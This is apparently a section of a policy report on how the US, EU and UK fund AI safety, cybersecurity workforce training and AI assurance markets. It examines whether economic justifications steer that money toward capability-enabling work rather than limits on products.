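The institutes programme also had its own review criteria, one of which was less neutral. In the first call, reviewers had to judge how well an institute would "accelerate the fielding of AI-powered innovation". A team working on ways to verify limits on training runs would have had trouble showing that it would do this. In 2021 NSF changed the criterion to whether the research would drive innovation in science, in parts of the economy or in meeting "societal needs", which was easier for such a team to address.

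### Themes come before reviewers

NSF and its partners chose the themes before reviewers saw any proposals, and that choice mattered most for safety. The 2021 call had six themes, and NSF planned about one award in each of the first five and two in the sixth, on education. Trustworthy AI was one of the first five, so NSF would fund about one proposal on it, however many excellent ones it received.

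Partner organisations influenced the institutes' themes through their funding. The Department of Agriculture paid for all of the 2021 farming and forestry theme. The Department of Education helped fund the education institutes, and the Defense Department helped fund one on the brain and AI. NIST, the standards agency that later housed the US AI Safety Institute, helped fund work on trustworthy AI. Each agency funded work close to its own mission, so the mix of institutes depended partly on which departments had money for AI, and that part would look much the same under a different public justification.

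Companies contributed too. One of them, IBM, helped to fund the cybersecurity theme in the 2021 call. In return, the winning universities had to offer IBM a free, non-exclusive licence to use any inventions from the research in its products and services. IBM could not take part in the review of proposals, and NSF kept the final decision.

### What the 29 institutes study

The booklet lists 27 institutes, and NSF added two more in 2025. Sorted by main theme, they divide as follows.

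| Main theme | Institutes | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and food | 5 | Robots and decision tools for farms |
| Education | 5 | Screening children for speech and language needs |
| Physics, astronomy, chemistry and materials | 5 | Designing molecules for drugs and catalysts |
| Foundations of AI, including optimisation and neuroscience | 5 | Theory and methods for generative models |
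| Networks and computing infrastructure | 3 | Running AI on mobile devices and local networks |
| Care, decisions and AI assistants | 3 | Helping older people with memory problems live at home |
| Weather and oceans | 1 | Forecasting models that forecasters can trust |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | AI agents that help people defend networks |
| Trust in AI | 1 | Whether and when people should trust AI systems |

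Only one of the 29 institutes (about 3%) is devoted entirely to trustworthiness. A generous count would include three (about 10%), adding the weather institute, which has "trustworthy AI" in its name, and the newer of the institutes on AI assistants. The cybersecurity institute does protective work, but none of the 29 has restraint as its main theme.

Sorting by theme misses some safety work. For example, one of the foundations institutes develops AI for the "safe, real-time learning and control" of complex physical systems. The Act's safety component should also add a little safety work in every sector institute. Most of the missed work is likely to be capability-enabling.

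The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is the only institute devoted to trust. It was one of seven institutes funded in the $140 million round that NSF announced in 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, and NSF and NIST share the cost. According to NSF, its researchers study what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical solutions deserve trust, and which policies can keep AI trustworthy. They also involve people from marginalised communities in designing AI systems, and NSF says they aim for AI practice guided by ethics and human rights as well as by innovation.

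TRAILS is hard for critics of economic framing to explain, because reviewers chose a project with much wider aims than the economic reason NSF gave for the theme. In its 2021 call, NSF said that trustworthiness was "key to accelerating its acceptance and adoption", and when the awards were announced, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said that it would help in "unleashing AI's potential benefits". Yet the research NSF funded might conclude that people should not trust some products. TRAILS mostly works on measurement, but its study of policies comes closer to restraint than the purpose of any other institute in the network.

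The second institute in the generous count is the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), led by Brown University. NSF announced it in 2025, in a $100 million round with the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. Its researchers aim to make assistants safer, more effective and better at adjusting to each user, which is almost by definition capability-enabling safety work.

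### Alignment as one goal among three

ARIA appears to come from the Strengthening AI theme, since the only other theme with awards due in 2025 was materials research. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) set three goals for Strengthening AI. Systems should understand the concepts they work with ("grounding"), change their behaviour when ordinary users correct them ("instructibility"), and act in line with the facts, human intentions and society's expectations ("alignment"). NSF warned that proposals that did not promise progress on all three goals were unlikely to be competitive.

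Under the rule, every serious proposal had to address alignment and include a rigorous plan for testing it, even if the team cared only about performance. But the rule also put alignment specialists at a disadvantage unless they joined a project to make AI more capable. Grounding and instructibility have obvious commercial value, while customers would pay for only some of the benefits of alignment. A funder that requires all three will therefore tend to get the alignment research that best fits with improving products.

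NSF had expected to make at least two awards under this theme, but ARIA seems to be the only new institute that resulted. The 2025 round also included a materials institute, a hub to connect the network, and second grants for three institutes from 2020. Those three study machine learning, AI in classrooms and the design of molecules.

NSF presented the two rounds quite differently. In its 2023 announcement, it wrote of "ethical and trustworthy AI systems" and of potential harms as well as innovation. In the 2025 headline, the stated aim was "to secure American leadership in AI", and Brian Stone, then running the agency, said that AI was "key to strengthening our workforce and boosting U.S. competitiveness". But NSF had written the call for the new 2025 institutes in August 2023, under the previous administration, so the new language cannot have shaped the themes or the proposals. It could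 at most have affected the final choice of winners and the decisions on renewals.

### The institute that lost its funding

In one of those decisions, in 2025, NSF did not renew the grant for AI2ES, the weather institute led by the University of Oklahoma. Its researchers, under the meteorologist Amy McGovern, set out to create trustworthy AI for environmental science, and NSF had held the institute up as an example of AI that people "can trust and, therefore, use". According to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES", because smaller grants to one or two researchers could not keep seven universities working together.

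NSF did not renew AI2ES despite the institute's strong economic case, although advocates of economic framing expect it to protect safety programmes when funding is tight. Philippe Tissot, one of the institute's leaders, told FedScoop that his campus alone had used the funding to train about 50 students, almost all of them American, and that "our competitors in other countries are not slowing down". The three institutes that NSF renewed that year could make similar claims about training, and at least one could also point to commercial results. NSF credited the machine learning institute with work behind major Google products and well-known image generators.

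NSF gave FedScoop no specific reason for dropping AI2ES and said that further awards remained possible, depending on appropriations, so we can't conclude that the institute's interest in trust was the reason. The administration had also proposed closing the research office of the national weather and ocean agency and had barred NSF from funding some topics, including environmental justice. As a weather and climate institute, AI2ES was exposed to both pressures. Riddle (2025) reported for NPR that the president also wanted to cut NSF's budget by more than half. An NSF programme officer told her that, before Congress had settled the budget, the threat "absolutely affected the decision-making" in his division.

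Granted AI, a company that tracks research funding, reports that in 2026 NSF also renewed an institute for physics, with about $24.9 million over five years, and one for optimisation, with $20 million. It found no open call for new institutes. If that continues, the balance between themes will depend on which existing institutes NSF renews, and a team with a new idea for safety research will be unable to propose an institute.

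### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023 NSF opened a smaller programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, that funded only safety research. Two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, co-funded it, and the three funders planned to spend about $20 million in total. Applicants had to specify what their system would guarantee and provide rigorous evidence for those guarantees. Suitable topics included monitoring AI systems for unexpected behaviour and inspecting how models work internally.

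Under an unusual rule, NSF's safety programme excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues took a similar position a year later, arguing that safety researchers should leave such improvements to ordinary progress. NSF took nearly the opposite approach in the institutes programme, warning applicants in 2021 that a proposal without a clear plan for "ambitious advances in foundational AI research" was unlikely to qualify.

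NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023. The call's second and last deadline was in January 2024, so the programme had no built-in continuation, whereas an institute might be funded for a second five years.

The choice of themes and the eligibility rules influenced what each programme funded much more than NSF's broader impacts criterion did. NSF ran both programmes in the same years and applies its two merit criteria to all proposals, so applicants to the safety programme also had to show broader impacts, with economic competitiveness among the examples. NSF still funded a full set of safety projects, which shows that the criterion does not keep safety research out or explain the small number of safety institutes.

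The comparison also supports the advocates' argument about size. TRAILS alone has a budget of about $20 million, as much as NSF and its partners planned for the whole safety programme. On a generous count of three institutes, the programme justified on economic grounds committed a tenth of its budget, about $60 million, to trustworthy AI. That is three times the planned safety budget, although a good part of the $60 million went to work that also makes products better.

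Neither programme made limits on AI a theme. The call devoted entirely to safety had no economic justification, yet it also concentrated on measurement and on building more dependable systems, so economic framing cannot be the only reason limits are missing from the institutes' themes. NSF's habit of funding computer science may matter more, because much of the research on limits is about law, inspection and international agreements.

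These two programmes also cannot show what NSF would have spent on safety if it had justified the institutes differently. They differed in size, grant length and funding source. The philanthropic partners may well have wanted the rule against capability research, in which case the rule reflects the donors' preferences more than the absence of an economic argument. Congress might also have funded far fewer institutes, or none, without the promise of jobs and leadership.

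### Training and computing bills in 2026

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved two bills that would extend this approach. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes many AI bills from the same meeting, including one to put the US institute into law. Another would require NSF to support training for a workforce that can build trustworthy AI systems. No member voted against the training bill, although one opposed a separate bill on teaching AI in schools.

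The training bill treats a shortage of skilled people as the obstacle to trustworthy AI. That is plausible for capability-enabling work, because companies want safer products and may not find enough engineers to make them, but less so for restraint, which is usually blocked because a limit would cost somebody money. People trained to build trustworthy systems could later use the same skills to test products for a regulator, but Roll Call describes the bill's purpose as training builders.

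The committee voted 29–0 for the second bill, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource is a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. The 2020 Act set up a task force to plan it, and it began as a pilot in 2024. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the bill, said the resource would help researchers "develop safe and trustworthy AI". He worried that advanced research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

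Shared computing could do more for independent safety research than another institute would, because academics often cannot afford the computing power to test large models or find out whether a proposed limit would work. But the same machines can serve any other kind of AI research, so how much safety research benefits will depend on the rules their operators use to choose between applications for computing time.

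Both bills still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and neither would provide money by itself. Meanwhile, NSF has begun to fund computing by another route. Its *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), published in July, calls for proposals for regional centres that would widen access to computing for scientific discovery. Proposals are due every November.

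## Cybersecurity funded as a workforce problem

Training was one requirement among several in NSF's AI institutes. In cybersecurity, it has for 25 years been one of the US government's main ways of addressing a safety problem. The programmes are based on the reasonable assumption that networks are insecure partly because too few people know how to defend them. But networks also need defending because companies sell flawed software. A government can train more people to deal with those flaws, or it can make companies responsible for reducing them.

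### How a security problem became a staffing problem

In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, added the security of federal computer systems to its list of high-risk areas. One reason, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), was a shortage of staff with the technical expertise to manage security controls. In 2000 the White House published a national plan for protecting information systems, which included a scholarship scheme to recruit new security staff into government.

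Congress followed with the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002, which authorised about $900 million over five years for research grants, research centres, degree programmes and doctoral traineeships. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 gave the scholarships their current legal basis and also covered research planning, public education and voluntary standards. Its opening sections authorise no additional money and rule out new regulatory power for any agency.

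The economic language became more prominent later. GAO described the 2018 National Cyber Strategy as seeking to "promote American prosperity by developing a superior U.S. workforce". The scholarships had existed for well over a decade by then, so that strategy cannot explain why the government originally chose training. A simpler explanation is that the government had its own vacancies and could train people to fill them without imposing costs on any company.

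### Counting the missing workers

Estimates of the shortage usually come from job advertisements or surveys. CyberSeek, a website supported by the standards agency NIST, compares the number of advertised cybersecurity jobs with the number of people already working in the field. ISC2, an association that sells professional certificates, surveys cybersecurity workers about how many staff their organisations need. In 2024 it estimated a worldwide shortage of about 4.8 million people, compared with 5.5 million already employed.

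Both methods can overstate the shortage. An employer may advertise the same job several times, and a manager may report needing five more people when the budget covers only one. Neither method shows whether employers could fill their vacancies by paying more or by accepting beginners. The publishers have little reason to be cautious. CyberSeek (2025) measures its impact by website traffic, media coverage, citations and congressional testimony, none of which requires its estimates to be accurate.

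The government does not know how many cybersecurity workers it already has. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) lists at least 63,934 employees costing $9.3 billion a year and 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion, as reported by 23 civilian agencies and including general IT staff. GAO called the totals incomplete and unreliable, and the contractor figures would imply a cost of about $1.25 million per person. Agencies disagreed about whom to count. The Environmental Protection Agency included anyone who spent at least 10% of their time on cyber work, the State Department used 25%, and 17 of the 23 agencies had no threshold. The government's personnel office launched an online dashboard in 2023 to help agencies plan, but GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that five of six selected agencies did not use it.

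Even a perfect count would treat the quality of software as fixed. Suppose faulty software creates F security tasks a year, each worker can handle h of them, and S workers are available. Then

gap = F / h − S.

If there are 300,000 tasks and each worker can do 1,000, a workforce of 200 is 100 people short. The government could close the gap by training 100 more people or by getting software companies to remove a third of the flaws. Someone who describes the problem only as a shortage of workers will tend to overlook the second option.

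AI makes estimates of the workforce gap even less stable, since it helps defenders work faster and attackers find more flaws. NSF is funding a project called AI Horizon to forecast which cybersecurity tasks AI will automate. A student who starts a degree because of today's gap may graduate into a very different job market.

### What the programmes pay for

CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for up to three years of university study. Graduates must then work in a government cybersecurity job, or an approved equivalent, for as long as their scholarship lasted. NSF runs the program with the personnel office and the Department of Homeland Security. Congress provided an average of about $55 million a year from 2016 to 2021. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), the budget was about $63 million in 2024 and $72 million in 2025, though most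 of the increase since 2016–2021 only matched inflation. By October 2025 the program had produced 5,341 graduates, and NSF reported that 95.3% had found qualifying jobs.

This record gives some support to advocates of economic framing, because a programme that mainly does protective work has kept its funding for 25 years under presidents of both parties. How much the programme adds is less certain, since many of the students would probably have gone into cybersecurity anyway. The scholarships' clearest contribution is several years of public service from people who could have gone straight to private companies.

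In 1999, the National Security Agency (NSA) began designating colleges as Centers of Academic Excellence if their cybersecurity teaching or research met its standards. More than 400 colleges now hold the designation, which makes them eligible for funding that includes the Pentagon's Cyber Service Academy scholarships. The Pentagon budgets more than $100,000 a year for each scholarship, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025).

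One of the designations is for cyber operations, and its courses teach students to break into systems as well as defend them. A graduate could use these skills to test a hospital's network, which is measuring work, or to enter a foreign government's network, which is not safety work. The NSA is the largest employer of CyberCorps graduates, with 846 hires. Job placement figures do not separate graduates who defend systems from those who attack them.

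NICE, a programme within NIST, coordinates cybersecurity education across government, colleges and companies. The *NICE Performance Plan* (NIST, 2025) gives the programme's mission as advancing "an integrated ecosystem of cybersecurity education, training, and workforce development". Its best-known product is the NICE framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and the knowledge and skills each requires. Colleges use the framework to design courses, and federal agencies use it to classify their staff. NICE's grants are small. *Grants Awarded to Develop Cyber Workforce* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NIST announced nine awards of up to $200,000 each, or at most $1.8 million in total.

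### What evaluators measured

Officials who have to defend a budget report the number of people they have trained and placed, because there is a record when a graduate takes a job. Prevented breaches are harder to report, since they leave no record if they never happen, and even when an attack visibly fails, it is hard to tell whether a new employee, better software or luck was responsible.

Congress has written this preference into law. The 2014 act, as amended, requires NSF to report CyberCorps graduates' placement rates, job titles and salaries, how long they take to find work, how long they stay, what remedial training they need, and how many are released from their obligations. Nothing on the list concerns the security of the agencies that employ the graduates. *Senate Report 115-263*, on a bill to expand the scheme, had the same emphasis, describing a target of placing at least 80%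 of scholars in federal agencies and an evaluation of hiring and retention.

Evaluations of these and related programmes have mostly examined employment and management.

| Evaluation | What it measured |
|---|---|
| GAO on CyberCorps, 2022 | Compliance with 19 legal requirements, and management of risks to the programme |
| NSF and the personnel office on CyberCorps, 2025 | Employers' satisfaction with interns and graduates, among other outcomes for participants |
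| GAO on NICE, 2023 | Use of nine practices for assessing performance |
| Study of the Centers of Academic Excellence, 2025 | The jobs that former students found |
| Energy Department on bonuses for cybersecurity staff | Departure rates in eight critical roles, and a staff survey |

None of them measured whether any organisation had become more secure. The closest result comes from the 2025 CyberCorps evaluation, in which 72% of supervisors said the scheme's graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs. But universities choose scholarship holders competitively, so these students may have been stronger before training.

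NSF's diagram of how CyberCorps is supposed to work helps explain the omission. It lists cybersecurity threats as "contextual factors", along with the economy and the media. The intended outcomes are mostly things like job placement, job satisfaction and retention. The closest to a security outcome is agency staff's capacity to deal with emerging technologies.

The evidence on the other programmes is weaker. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2023) found that NIST had set no performance measures for NICE and had left the job to volunteers, who found it too difficult. By February 2026 NICE was recording attendance at its events, but GAO still considered all eight of its recommendations unfulfilled. NCyTE (2025), a cybersecurity training centre at a community college, judged the Centers of Academic Excellence by how well former students' jobs matched standard work roles. Civilian government agencies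 told GAO about 129 initiatives to recruit, train or keep cyber staff, but had evaluated only 13 of them in any respect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that there was little public research on CyberCorps and based its own study on interviews with the academics who run the scheme at their universities.

A better evaluation would be difficult but possible. Federal agencies already have to report on their information security programmes each year. Researchers could compare how quickly agencies fix known flaws, or how often hired testers break in, before and after CyberCorps graduates arrive. They would also need to compare these agencies with similar ones that hired no graduates. The effect of a few graduates in a large department might be too small to detect, but the study would at least test whether training them improves security.

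### Graduates without jobs to go to

In 2025 the government stopped hiring many of the people it had paid to train. There were early signs at the CyberCorps job fair that January, where 946 students attended, up from 835 the previous year, while the number of agency representatives fell from 426 to 338. The new administration then froze federal hiring. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that the delays kept trained students out of government cybersecurity jobs.

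CyberScoop reported that some scholars lost job or internship offers from agencies. Under their contracts, scholars who did not find a qualifying job within 18 months of graduating could see their scholarships turn into loans, often of more than $100,000. The Pentagon's scholarship scheme had a similar problem. The NSA was among the employers that had frozen hiring, and the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office warned in May 2025 that most of the scheme's graduates would go to private industry without prompt job offers.

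During the government shutdown that autumn, the personnel office told CyberScoop that it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time. MeriTalk reported that the government had not yet required any scholars to repay. NSF also paused new enrolments. It had awarded 477 scholarships to students who enrolled in 2024, but only 64 to those who had enrolled in 2025 by October. Because students also needed internships, 27 universities took on 76 of their own scholars for paid summer research. GenCyber, an NSF- and NSA-funded programme of summer camps for schoolchildren and teachers, served about 1,900 people in 2024 and did not run in 2025.

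Even as a measure of employment, the headline placement rate of 95.3% was slow to reflect the hiring crisis. It appears to cover everyone who has graduated since the scheme began, so another hundred graduates without jobs would lower it by less than two percentage points. NSF's figures on how long graduates take to find work leave out anyone still looking.

The scheme's budget was higher in 2025 than in 2024, which fits the advocates' claim that a workforce argument can protect funding. But the argument protected training money better than it protected the jobs that graduates were supposed to fill. If a graduate goes to a private company instead, the public loses the benefit of the scheme that was least likely to have happened without it. The graduate may still do useful protective work, but a company would probably have hired them without the scholarship.

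NSF lifted the enrolment pause in January 2026 and relaunched the scheme as CyberAICorps, which covers the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. NSF announced the first awards under the new name in July. CyberCorps had already funded some AI safety education. For example, it paid for the cybersecurity institute in NSF's AI network to develop six courses, including one on AI alignment.

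That same month, the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026). Officials still cited a national shortage of skilled cybersecurity professionals when NIST announced the NICE grants in September. There could be both a shortage and a large number of applicants if experienced specialists are scarce and beginners are plentiful. In that case, paid first jobs would reduce the shortage more than additional places on introductory courses.

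### Making software companies responsible

Software companies usually use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for damage caused by security flaws. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, which also included plans for the workforce, called for a law that would stop companies with market power from fully disclaiming liability and would set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed secure development practices would have some protection from lawsuits. The law would not ban any product, but it would limit what companies could sell without risking large costs, so it counts as restraint.

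The strategy's workforce plans advanced further than its liability plans. The workforce plans received a separate national strategy four months later, and by June 2024 the White House had collected commitments and initiatives from 14 agencies. The liability plans required legislation, and Congress had passed none when the administration left office in January 2025. But officials had suspended meetings of the workforce effort's coordinating group by February 2025, and a promised progress report had still not appeared in March 2026.

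The liability proposal could have failed even if nobody had described cybersecurity as a source of jobs, so its failure does not show that the workforce argument defeated it. Agencies could expand training under their existing powers, and no company stood to lose from it. Liability needed the approval of Congress and would have imposed costs on a powerful industry. Training may have made it easier for politicians to appear active without confronting software companies, but the programme records contain no direct evidence of that.

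The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. National authorities will be able to order unsafe products off the market, and fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

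The EU law is evidence against the theory that economic framing leads governments away from restraint. Its legal basis is the EU's power to improve its single market, and one of its purposes is to replace differing national rules with a common set. EU lawmakers thus used an economic justification for a law that can keep products off the market. Their argument was about trade between countries, though, and an argument about jobs or national leadership might not have led to the same law.

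### People to enforce the limits

Supporters of training can reply that limits on insecure products also require skilled people. Companies need them to find and fix flaws before selling a product, and regulators need them to check whether companies have done so. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore requires EU countries to promote cybersecurity skills and to give their enforcement authorities suitably skilled staff. The EU centre that helps develop the cybersecurity industry supports the promotion of skills where appropriate.

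If D is the number of extra people that companies and regulators need because of the limits, the earlier equation becomes

gap = F / h + D − S.

In the example, removing a third of the flaws saves the work of 100 people. If companies then need 30 more engineers and regulators need 10 more inspectors, the gap falls from 100 to 40. The saving can be large because a company that fixes a flaw before selling its software spares every customer from dealing with it. The gap could still grow at first, while companies check their older products and before customers see the benefit.

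Some CyberCorps jobs already involve enforcement. NSF's sample job descriptions include a forensic specialist in California who recovers electronic evidence of hazardous waste violations, and a post that involves auditing agencies' compliance with security rules for criminal justice data. Training and legal limits can therefore support each other, but trained people can enforce a limit only if lawmakers have adopted one and a regulator has the money to hire them. Congress already requires at least 70% of CyberCorps placements to go to executive agencies, and it could reserve some of those for agencies that check the security of commercial products.

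## Security and AI testing funded as industries to grow

When a government treats safety as a product for its companies to sell, officials report revenue, exports and the number of firms, whereas officials who run training schemes report how many people they have trained. Revenue, exports and firm counts measure an industry's growth, but they can be misleading about safety. Suppose a new tool halves the price of testing an AI system and companies buy 50% more tests. Testers' revenue falls by a quarter even though companies are testing more. Security firms may also earn more in a year of serious attacks than in a quiet one, and a test sold abroad counts as an export even if it protects nobody at home.

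The European Union has taken this approach to cybersecurity, and the UK has taken it to AI testing.

### The EU's cybersecurity centre

In 2021 the EU created the European Cybersecurity Industrial, Technology and Research Competence Centre, based in Bucharest, and a network of national centres to work with it. A launch announcement carried by IEU Monitoring listed its aims as strengthening Europe's cybersecurity capacities, research excellence and "the competitiveness of the Union's industry in the cybersecurity field". According to EUR-Lex's *European cybersecurity network and competence centre*, the centre has an essential role in the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the use of digital technology, and contributes to the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe.

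The economic framing affected what the centre could do, because EU laws need a legal basis in the treaties. Legislators based *Regulation (EU) 2021/887* (2021) on one treaty article about industry and another about research. The industry article, 173(3), allows the EU to support the competitiveness of its companies but rules out harmonising national laws. Legislators could therefore use it to fund better defences, but not to set common rules that keep insecure products off the market. They based those rules, in the Cyber Resilience Act, on the EU's power over its single market, which is also an economic justification.

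The EU supported the industry but still limited its products, adopting the Cyber Resilience Act three years after creating the centre. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New Cybersecurity Competence Centre and network* reports that the centre will close after 31 December 2029 unless the EU extends its mandate following an evaluation. If the evaluators look mainly at the sales of European security firms, the centre could earn an extension without making any network safer. They could instead check whether organisations that use the technology it funded suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organisations that do not.

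### Estimating the UK's AI assurance market

The UK's policy concerns AI assurance, which includes testing AI systems, auditing the companies that build them and advising on risk. In *Assuring growth*, a report for the Social Market Foundation think tank, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) argued that demand for assurance technology was growing and that the UK could get a head start in selling it. They included AI alignment tools in this technology.

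Four months later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its first estimate of the market in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The report estimated that 524 suppliers employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use up). Only 84 of the suppliers specialised in assurance. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms or 43% of the total, so the assurance industry overlaps heavily with the industry that builds AI.

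The number of suppliers depends on the definition. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 companies in its foreword but refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction. A government study in 2023 found only 17 specialist firms, so the market seems to have grown quickly, although a more thorough search may explain part of the increase.

DSIT commissioned the market estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics. It also paid for a survey of 1,347 business leaders, interviews with 30 more and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Frontier estimated in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That is roughly 18% a year for eleven years. Ten months later, DSIT gave a figure of £18.8 billion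 for the same year in its roadmap, which would require growth of about 30% a year. It did not explain in the roadmap how it arrived at the higher figure.

The higher forecast depended on the country addressing "barriers to widespread AI adoption". DSIT had earlier called assurance a "derivative product", because companies that use more AI will probably buy more assurance. An official whose target is to grow this market therefore has a reason to want AI to spread quickly. A rule that delayed the release of a dangerous system could shrink the market, although compulsory testing would enlarge it.

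### What the UK has funded

In the roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with people because it judged the market not yet mature enough for the other two. It excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap. Buyers could learn that a tester was competent, but they would have no official certificate showing that the AI system was safe. Product certification is also the option closest to restraint, because a government could later ban the sale of uncertified systems.

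The roadmap's main spending commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and managing the risks of highly capable AI. Feryal Clark (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that a "world-leading AI assurance market" would increase trust and drive economic growth. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an AI policy database, describes the fund as focused on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. A project to test AI systems for one of those sectors would fit easily, but a project on when to shut down a powerful general-purpose model might not fit the sectors, even though it would suit the fund's stated purpose.

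DSIT promised to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. That January, the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's public institute for measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a "central pillar" of the innovation fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone". If the money came out of the £11 million, it used about 95% of the fund. The OECD's entry, which its analysts updated in late July 2026, lists no recipients.

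The case for publicly funding the centre's measurement work is fairly strong, because a reliable testing method benefits every company that uses it. DSIT also wrote that the market gave companies little incentive to invest in new assurance methods. Even so, the centre's public justification is partly economic. In ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, links its work to "economic growth and national security".

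The innovation fund is also about twenty times the size of DSIT's previous scheme of this kind, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme, which ended in March 2025, awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on ways to audit AI systems for bias. The increase is what advocates of economic framing would predict, but the framing may not be the reason for it. DSIT was already promoting assurance as an industry during the earlier scheme, and AI became more capable between the two.

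The UK has spent far more on AI companies in general. When a member of the House of Lords asked about support for start-ups in AI safety and governance, the government first cited up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which aims to create "national AI champions" (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). Safety start-ups can presumably benefit from that money, but they have to compete with every other kind of AI company.

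The government has also begun to act as a customer. In August 2026 it opened the first competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI for public services. *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) lists four topics: productivity in the health service, more efficient computing, AI for defence, and security testing for AI agents. A government that buys security tests to protect its own services has a good reason to want them to find flaws, while the developer of an AI agent may not.

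### Which tests find buyers

Most of DSIT's assurance policy concerns tests that companies commission voluntarily. DSIT's research found that most customers wanted assurance mainly to protect their reputations. Of the business leaders it surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 35% had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Few companies will order a test they have never heard of, although familiarity with a test does not prove demand for it.

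A simple model shows how the choice depends on what happens to the results. Suppose a developer believes its product will pass a test with probability q. A pass brings extra profit G, a published failure costs L, and the test itself costs f. The developer buys the test if

qG − (1 − q)L > f, which is the same as q > (f + L) / (G + L).

If a pass is worth £200,000, a published failure costs £1 million and the test costs £20,000, the developer buys the test only when the chance of passing is above 85%, so the riskiest products go untested. If the developer can keep a failure secret, failing costs nothing beyond the test fee, and the test is worth buying whenever the chance of passing is above 10%. More products are then tested, but the public hears only about the ones that pass.

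A failed test result has some value even if the developer keeps it secret, because the developer can fix the fault before release. This makes capability-enabling tests easy to sell. A company will happily pay to learn that its chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds, since it can correct them and sell a better chatbot. But acting on a finding that nobody should release the system at all may cost the developer all of its expected sales.

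Few other buyers would pay for that finding. A hospital wants to know whether it should use a system, not whether anyone should. An insurer might refuse to cover the system, but it cares only about losses its policies would pay for. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers and investors already ask for evidence of assurance. That pressure could make developers more careful, even if neither group wants to stop a profitable product. A rival would benefit from the finding but would have no access to the system and little credibility.

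The people who would gain most from testing an AI system are those it might harm, but there are usually too many of them, each with too little at stake, to hire a tester together. Frontier Economics lists such positive externalities as one of four barriers to the market's growth, along with unequal information, uncertainty about the future of AI, and poor coordination. Public money could pay for the missing tests, but an official with a revenue target would have little reason to choose them over tests that more customers want.

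A tester who wants repeat business also has a reason to go easy on a client. Let F be the future fees the client might pay, and d the increase in the chance of losing the client after a critical report. Let p be the chance that someone later discovers that the tester softened its findings, and R what the tester would then lose. Financial interest favours an honest report only if

pR > dF.

If a client's future fees are worth £1 million to a tester, and a critical report makes losing the client 60 percentage points more likely, reporting honestly costs the tester £600,000 on average. Softening the findings costs only £300,000 on average if the tester has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose £3 million. A conscientious tester may report honestly anyway, but under this payment system it would expect to lose £300,000 more by doing so.

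### Separating payment from judgement

Reformers can change any of the four quantities. Publishing reports raises p, because outsiders have more chances to spot a mistake. Licensing testers raises R, because a dishonest one could lose its licence. The UK's approach so far is gentler. In June 2026 DSIT launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, to write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*). A voluntary code adds little to R unless breaking it has consequences, but DSIT hopes a certification or registration scheme will follow.

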